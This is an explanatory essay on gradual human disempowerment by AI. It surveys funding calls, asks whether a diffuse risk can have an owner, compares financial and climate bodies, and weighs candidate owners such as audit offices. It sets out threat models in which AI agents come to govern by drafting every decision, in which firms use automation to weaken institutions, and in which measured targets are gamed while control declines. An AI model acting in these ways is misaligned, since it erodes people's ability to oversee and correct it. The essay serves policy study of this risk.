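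A $2 million to $4 million themed round on human self-enhancement and empowerment is closest to the paper's reasoning. Its organisers worry that AI could replace humanity, and hope that improving human intelligence will let people keep pace "both economically and ecologically". In the paper's terms, this would preserve implicit alignment by keeping people useful. But the enhancement would have to work quickly. For example, a genetic method that affected only children would take about twenty years to produce adult workers, while companies can replace an AI model within months. The round also does not directly address elections, company law or the other means of explicit control.

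### Calls that could fund the work under another name

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, issued a *Request for proposals* on AI governance that covers six subjects, including law, policy development, and strategic analysis and threat modelling. A historical study of groups that kept their property after losing their economic role could qualify under the last of these. The call mentions permanent disempowerment among the extreme risks, but as something that misaligned AI does to humanity, so an applicant would first have to explain why AI that follows instructions could lead to the same result.

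The funder's conditions favour established researchers. It usually prefers to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year, wants a track record or experienced advisers, and generally discourages proposals for new organisations with broad aims. These conditions are sensible ways to avoid wasting money, but they are hard to meet when the problem is broad by definition and has few experienced specialists. A narrow study at an existing university would have a better chance of funding than a new institute for gradual disempowerment.

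Coefficient Giving's 2026 *Request for Proposals*, a different call from the same funder, offers almost exactly what such a problem lacks. It provides between $200,000 and more than $50 million for "Launchpad Funds", each ideally led by one person accountable for an entire problem, and seeks problems that fall between existing programmes. However, it covers only global health and wellbeing, with lead poisoning as a typical example. A manager can track lead levels in children's blood, whereas human influence has no accepted measure yet. But the call allows themes without a numerical target, so the lack of a measure alone would not have ruled out a similar fund for gradual disempowerment.

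Another 2026 funding call concerned risks from interactions among many AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, the British research funder, as partners. It offered up to $1 million per project over one or two years, with applications due on 8 August and decisions expected in the autumn. The partners argue that making individual models safe is not enough, and they want research on collusion, destabilising dynamics and agency that emerges from groups of AI systems. The call cites earlier work by Critch and Krueger but does not mention gradual disempowerment.

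Simulations of the production web or of ideas spreading among AI systems could fit this call well. A study of whether citizens can still change a council's decisions would fit only if the council used several interacting agents. Applicants also had to show why commercial interests would not solve their problem. Gradual disempowerment easily meets this requirement, since no customer pays a company to preserve the influence of people in general. The call excluded lobbying and advocacy for specific legislation, so it could not fund a campaign to tax AI revenue or require human oversight.

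The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards. By then the programme had £27 million from governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It is mainly about alignment in the narrow sense.

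The most relevant of the three projects highlighted in the announcement is by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues. They plan to design incentives and "rules of the game" for deployed AI systems, and to study how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time. This work could help institutions keep control of the AI they use. The other two projects aim to make an AI's reasoning easier to inspect and its training more predictable. None of the three is about people losing influence across society, and gradual disempowerment is not among the announcement's stated aims.

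A project such as AHA Labs would face practical obstacles with almost any funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires non-profits to have charitable status or a legal host, and the multi-agent call requires independent researchers to find a host before they receive money. ACS already had Epistea to receive grants and handle administration. A newcomer with a good measurement idea may first have to find a similar host.

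## Can a diffuse risk have an owner?

A grant pays people to work on a problem but doesn't make them responsible for whether it gets worse. ACS could spend its funding well and publish excellent papers, and still be unable to stop a council from losing control of its housing decisions. Whether any organisation could take on that responsibility depends on what owning a risk involves.

### The four conditions

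Owning a problem requires a mandate, a way to measure it, the means to act and someone to answer to. A city's water authority usually has all four. The law makes it responsible for safe drinking water, it tests samples for bacteria, it can shut a contaminated main, and its director has to explain any outbreak to the council. Without the tests, the authority would not know when to act. If it could not shut a main, it could only warn people, and if its director answered to nobody, residents would have to trust the authority to do its job.

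A university team that studies waterborne disease is responsible for the quality of its research, not for how many people fall ill. The four conditions apply to research too, but they are much easier to meet. A team can choose its own mandate, judge its progress by the questions it has answered, do the work with a modest budget, and report to its funders and peers. After the December 2025 workshop, one attendee complained that it was nobody's job to think about life after AGI. The attendee was describing a lack of research ownership, which a few salaries could fix. Responsibility for whether people keep their influence is much harder to assign.

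### The case against an owner

The argument that nobody can own the outcome has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An owner needs a measure of the problem and the means to act on it.
2. No agreed measure of human influence exists.
3. The means to act lie with many states, firms and users.
4. Therefore, no organisation can own the outcome.

The owner of a risk needs a way to measure it and some means of acting on it, but neither has to be complete. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for dangers to the UK's financial system as a whole, makes policy every quarter. Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* that no set of indicators can guide the committee perfectly.

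No agreed measure of human influence exists, since the planned indices have no data and the existing studies cover only chatbot users or formal votes. But a body can be given responsibility for a risk before there is an agreed way to measure it. When the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010 to watch for dangers across its financial system, the law instructed the board to develop a common set of indicators with three new European supervisory authorities. The lack of a measure may therefore be a reason to appoint somebody to build one.

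A single worldwide measure may never be possible. In *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, written for the World Bank, Alsop and Heinsohn (2005) point out that empowerment concerns relationships between people, which differ from country to country, and conclude that any measurement should use locally defined variables. That makes a global index difficult, but it suits an owner with a limited territory fairly well. A council can count how many of its policy changes reach individual housing decisions, even if nobody can compare the result with the influence of Japanese voters or Brazilian musicians.

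The means to act are spread across many institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford basic needs. Managing this risk at its source is difficult because people want AI that can do many tasks. Most of the work would therefore come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. That work belongs to employers, courts, schools and welfare ministries, few of which think of themselves as AI safety organisations.

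Experts hold some actors more responsible than others for addressing AI risks, however. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor on their vulnerability to it and their responsibility for addressing it. They rated users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but in most cases as no more than moderately responsible. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

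The study defines responsibility by an actor's ability to address a risk, its obligation to do so, and how far it contributes to the harm. But the experts gave a single rating for all three, so the results don't show whether they thought developers could prevent a given harm or merely ought to try. They also rated broad risks such as the centralisation of power, not gradual disempowerment itself. Saeri and colleagues admit that their scale may suit sudden security failures better than gradual social change. Still, the study gives some reason to think that a few kinds of organisation have much more of the means to address the risk than the third premise suggests.

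The argument refutes the claim that some organisation could own the outcome for the whole world today, but it is much weaker against an owner for one country or sector. Fabien Roger suggested another way to divide the problem in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Roger thought it might be better to work directly on the conditions that would keep people in charge, such as the lack of strong legal rights for AI systems, than on something "systemic". A legislature could own that condition by deciding whether an AI may hold property.

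Dividing the problem makes each part easier to own, but it leaves a gap if losses in one system spread to others, which is the paper's fifth claim. A labour ministry, an election commission and a media regulator could each do their job well while nobody noticed that automated firms were using their profits to weaken all three.

### The problem of many hands

When the means are spread among many actors, it is also hard to say who is at fault. Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Many officials contribute in different ways to a modern state's decisions, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

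Suppose the housing office wrongly refuses a family a home. Several people contributed to the mistake, and each has an excuse that is at least partly true. The councillors who cut the budget never saw the file. The manager who bought the AI agent relied on the supplier's tests. The supplier's engineers assumed that an officer would check each decision, but the officer had four minutes to do so.

Thompson rejects two common ways of assigning responsibility. Hierarchical responsibility blames whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the case. Collective responsibility blames the whole organisation, so no person has to answer for anything in particular. He prefers personal responsibility, which depends on whether a person's action or failure to act contributed to the result and whether they acted knowingly and freely. By this test, a manager who learned that officers were skimming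 files and then cut their reading time again is responsible for that decision, though not for everything that went wrong.

The philosopher Philip Pettit went further in 2007 and described a problem of "no hands", in which a group is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members are. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that Thompson and Pettit both reached their conclusions too quickly, mainly because of a mistake of method. Their warning seems right for the housing office, where it is probably possible to identify who removed the right to appeal to a human, even if no one can say who caused the town to lose control.

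Responsibility is harder to assign for gradual disempowerment than for a badly run office. A firm's director can often truthfully say that automating one more department was reasonable at the time and that a competitor would have done it anyway. If competition leaves the director almost no choice, it is hard to judge whether the director acted freely. Personal responsibility therefore covers identifiable decisions well, but not the combined effect of millions of purchases.

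However, someone can own a risk without being to blame for the harm, just as a fire brigade is responsible for putting out fires it did not start. The problem of many hands therefore does not rule out an owner for a diffuse risk. It is a reason to name one in advance, because everyone involved will have an excuse once the harm has happened.

### Two authorities for financial stability

Financial regulators faced a similar problem before 2008. Supervisors checked banks individually, and each bank could look sound even though many depended on the same mortgages and on loans from one another. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which established the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), describes responsibility for analysing system-wide risk as fragmented between authorities at different levels, with no mechanism to ensure that somebody would identify such risks, issue clear warnings and follow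 them up.

The EU and the UK each created an owner after the crisis, but gave it different powers.

| | ESRB | FPC |
|---|---|---|
| Began work | January 2011 | April 2013, after two years as an interim committee |
| Measures | A dashboard of risk indicators | Indicators and stress tests |
| Strongest power | Recommendations that recipients must follow or explain why not | Binding directions to two UK regulators |
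| Answers to | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU | The UK Parliament |

The ESRB has no binding powers, so it has to persuade. According to *Building on a decade of success* (2024), the ESRB has issued four warnings and 30 recommendations on its own initiative. In three of the warnings, it told a total of 18 countries that their housing markets were vulnerable. All 18 tightened their rules, but the ESRB later judged the response sufficient in only eight.

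Recommendations seem to work better. Across the 24 that the ESRB had assessed, recipients fully or largely complied in 77% of cases and adequately explained their inaction in another 20%. These results come from a group chaired by the ESRB's first vice-chair, and they measure compliance, not whether finance became safer. The recipients were mostly public authorities that care about their standing with one another, whereas a company that would lose customers by complying might prefer to explain why it hadn't.

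The FPC can also direct a regulator to act, and under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, as amended, the regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practicable. The Treasury defines the tools that these directions can use, and both Houses of Parliament must normally approve those tools first. The committee can't direct a regulator to act against one named firm or to do something outside that regulator's powers. Even this fairly strong owner therefore acts through other bodies, which suggests that an owner doesn't need to hold all of the means itself.

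By 2024 the FPC had not used several of its binding powers, including those over mortgage lending. In 2014 it had instead recommended that loans that are large relative to income make up no more than 15% of new mortgages, and the regulators acted on the recommendation. Having binding powers in reserve may make recommendations more persuasive, although the record can't prove it. Bennett and colleagues justify the stronger powers by pointing to the period before the crisis, when warnings were not always enough. Most countries have been more cautious. Of the 47 countries with a multi-agency financial stability committee in 2018, 34 gave it only a coordinating role and three let it impose changes directly.

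When both authorities started, banks already kept accounts in money, and supervisors could demand to see them. Even so, the ESRB's review group complains that it doesn't get detailed data quickly enough and wants the law to require automatic sharing. An owner of gradual disempowerment would start with less, because no housing office, newspaper or freight company has to report how many of its decisions a person could still change.

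Regulators also license banks and can order them to hold more capital. When the pandemic began, the FPC cut one such requirement, a buffer against losses, to zero so that banks could keep lending. Organisations that use AI have no common regulator with a comparable tool.

The FPC's goal was also clearer, because hardly anybody wants a banking collapse. Its mandate still contains a trade-off, since it must avoid significantly harming the financial sector's ability to support growth. A body that owned the risk of gradual disempowerment would face a harder trade-off, because it would have to say how much delegation to AI is too much when people often delegate decisions by choice.

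Finally, both bodies followed a crisis that made the harm from fragmented responsibility obvious. The European Commission asked for advice in November 2008, and the ESRB began work a little over two years later. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such a crisis. If it did, people could already have lost too much influence to build an institution in response.

### Assessing a problem without controlling it

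The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows what an organisation can do without power over the outcome. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write reports that assess published research and state how certain each finding is. The IPCC (2024) describes these reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so they can compare possible responses without telling governments which to choose. The IPCC does not conduct its own research or monitor the climate.

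In terms of the four conditions, the IPCC has a mandate to assess, can draw on other people's measurements, and answers to its member governments, but it has no means of cutting emissions. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen from about 350 parts per million in 1988 to more than 420. This does not mean the IPCC has failed at its job, because it owns the assessment, while governments and companies remain responsible for the outcome.

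The IPCC began without needing a crash like that of 2008, but it had a large scientific literature and data that included direct measurements of carbon dioxide since 1958. It has also improved the data by writing the methods that countries use to count their emissions for the UN climate convention. Those emissions can be compared because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every country. An IPCC for gradual disempowerment would currently have few studies to assess and no common unit for their results, since a vote, a strike or a right of appeal can matter a great deal in one place and hardly at all in another.

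The closest existing body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. SpaceDaily reported in February 2026 that the panel aims to be to AI what the IPCC is to global warming. The General Assembly approved its 40 members that month by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). *AI explained*, published by the UN information centre UNRIC, describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

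The panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covers, one of which combines cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety. A loss of human influence could fit there, or under the panel's headings for the economy and democracy, so it may be split across several chapters. The panel also warns that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act, which is a particular difficulty for a body whose job is to assess evidence.

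Assessment can also weaken accountability if it is vague about who does what. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it. Yet the panel's report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Omitting these people from the definition is a serious flaw when everyone already has an excuse for not taking responsibility, but a later report could easily correct it.

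The political problem could be harder to fix. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke argues that bodies like the panel weaken when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The panel lacks the support of the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

### Would people act without an owner?

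A diffuse risk doesn't need an owner if people will see the danger and deal with it anyway. This possibility came up in the comments on Forethought's launch announcement in early 2025, when a reader asked whether the new group would work on plans to avoid gradual disempowerment.

A member of the team replied that the subject was definitely in scope and that Douglas had spoken at a seminar, but that opinions differed. Two colleagues were "pretty worried", but the team member was less sure the work was worth doing compared with other projects, for three reasons. People would probably foresee the bad scenarios and stop them, especially with advanced AI to help. The more likely scenarios might be strange without being particularly bad. Where the outcome would be bad, it seemed hard to steer history away from it.

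Another commenter answered that many people did not see the danger, including people in AI safety, who had been too optimistic about companies putting safety before competition. The commenter added that even people who saw it might be unable to stop it, because each actor would gain by continuing while the others held back. The commenter also accused the team member of the fallacy of assuming that if the problem is real, other people will address it, so we needn't. The two disagreed less about the difficulty of steering. The commenter accepted that making the problem tractable might take a lot of work, but thought it was neglected and important enough to justify that work.

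The team member's first reason is a forecast that history supports only in some cases. Governments foresaw the damage to the ozone layer and agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, which few companies made and which had affordable substitutes. They have also foreseen climate change for decades, but emissions have kept rising. Foresight seems to be enough when acting is cheap and few actors have to agree. Neither condition is likely to hold for gradual disempowerment if automation is as profitable as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

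Sahoo is more pessimistic and doubts that directing officials' attention to slow dangers would solve the problem. Sahoo argues that institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it to save money, so the people who might act on a warning have less and less say. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it explains how a danger could keep growing even when it is well known.

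The charge of fallacy is partly unfair. A small team has to choose between projects, and it is reasonable to prefer one that nobody else would take on. The same reasoning does become dangerous when every group follows it, as a standard model called the volunteer's dilemma shows. Suppose several groups would all benefit if at least one of them did some work, and the work costs whoever does it a quarter of that benefit. They can't coordinate, so each acts with a probability at which acting and waiting are equally attractive. With *n* groups, the chance that nobody acts is

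0.25^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The chance that no group acts is about 6% with two groups and 21% with ten. It rises with the number of groups because each relies on the others to act. Real groups can talk to one another, which should lower these figures, and a clear mandate lowers them further by establishing which group is expected to act.

The commenter was right that the problem was neglected, and it still is, with only a handful of dedicated projects by late 2026. But neglect alone does not make work valuable. The team member doubted that the likely outcomes are bad and that anyone could change them, and both doubts would remain even if nobody else were working on the problem. The commenter called the first doubt a possible crux. More data would not settle it, because it depends on how much influence matters to people who are otherwise well off.

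### The price of a dedicated owner

Once a problem has an owner, others may stop feeling responsible for it. If a council appoints an officer for human oversight, department heads may stop checking their own AI systems. In finance, the new authorities did not replace the supervisors of individual banks. Saeri and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers and governments keep primary responsibility and others add further layers of defence.

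The owner may also reduce the problem to what it can count. If an authority required officers to overrule at least 5% of an agent's drafts, a busy office could meet the target by changing a few good decisions at random. The figure would look good while control got worse, much as police in Christiano's scenario lower reported crime without preventing it. Unannounced tests with planted errors are harder to manipulate than targets, but they are expensive and cover only what the testers think to check.

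An owner also needs information from the organisations it monitors. Anthropic employees co-wrote the largest study of disempowerment in chatbot use, and outsiders would have needed the company's permission to run the same study. A monitor that depends on such permission, or on the companies' money and former staff, has a reason not to embarrass them. A legal right to data would help, as it does in banking.

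Making part of the state the owner creates a further problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another can simply shift the burden. Citizens who rely on the government to redistribute the profits of AI become more dependent on it, at a time when it may need them less. Similarly, an authority with access to everyone's AI logs could become a tool for surveillance. The authority would need powers over the state's own use of AI, and citizens would need to be able to challenge the authority in court.

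Leaving a risk without an owner also does harm. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share responsibility and none really holds it. They add that developers under competitive pressure may push governments for weaker rules, so the two groups that experts consider most responsible could fail together. The most immediate harm is the loss of a baseline. If nobody records how many faulty decisions housing officers catch in 2027, researchers in 2037 won't be able to collect those data or show how far the officers' skill has fallen.

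Different kinds of owner have different drawbacks. A body that measures and publishes, without targets or powers to punish, avoids most of the danger of surveillance and manipulation while still establishing a baseline. It would be too weak to stop competing firms from automating, so it should be given powers later, but the measurements should not wait for them.

### Could AI companies be the owners?

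AI companies have the most technical knowledge, and experts in the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues gave developers of general-purpose AI some of the highest ratings for responsibility. But in November 2026 the companies' leaders publicly argued about what the goal should be. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they wanted to keep humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

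That distinction is clear for a single car journey but less so for gradual disempowerment, because the housing agent only completes tasks. Nobody asks it to govern the town, but it does so to some extent once it drafts every decision and no officer can judge its work. A company could therefore sincerely oppose rule by AI and still sell the products that bring it about.

A company can give itself a mandate, but it can also change it, as Workshop Labs' founders suggest by having a looser mission since they joined Thinking Machines. It can measure how people use its own models, but not what happens inside a ministry that uses several. It can, for example, train a model to encourage users to decide for themselves. It answers mainly to investors, who may lose money if customers need less automation than they planned to buy. AI companies could therefore own the behaviour of their models towards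 users, and probably should. They are badly placed to own the question of whether a bank still needs human lenders, since the bank is their customer.

### Four candidates

The same conditions give different results for the organisations that might take on more of the problem.

| | Mandate | Measure | Means to act | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Self-chosen | None yet | Research and persuasion | Donors, its university, other researchers |
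| Workshop series | Self-chosen | None | Bringing researchers together | Nobody formally |
| RAND-style monitor | From a funder or client | Partial, for formal decisions | Publishing results | Its funder or client |
| Public authority | From a law | Partial, if organisations must report | Rules within its territory | Parliament and the courts |

ACS could own a research question, such as when a composite agent stops serving its parts, and its hosts and donors could judge whether it was making progress. It would need steadier funding and probably a clearer public commitment, because gradual disempowerment is only one of its subjects. It would be unfair to hold ACS responsible for whether disempowerment happens, since it has no power over any firm or state.

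The workshop series is less suited to owning even the research. Its organisers have brought useful people together, but no one has to report on what became of the questions raised at earlier workshops. A small permanent staff could change that by keeping a public list of open questions and asking researchers to return with answers.

A monitoring body using RAND's metrics could come closer to the IPCC's role. Each year, it could sample institutions and publish how many of their decisions people could still make without AI. It would need access to those institutions, and the ones with the most to hide would be the least likely to grant it. The body could be responsible for the measurement as long as its funding did not depend on the firms it studied.

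Only a public authority could plausibly meet all four conditions for an outcome, and only within its own territory. No country has given a public body this specific task. A national audit office may be a better place to start than a new regulator for every use of AI, which would be slow and contentious. Many audit offices already have access to government records and report to parliament. The office could have selected agencies switch off their AI systems for two weeks, and it could plant errors in their files. It would publish the results, and parliament would then have to decide what to do about any agency that failed. These tests would not cover companies, culture or other countries, where much of the danger lies, but ministers could no longer claim they had no way of knowing whether their own officials were still in control.
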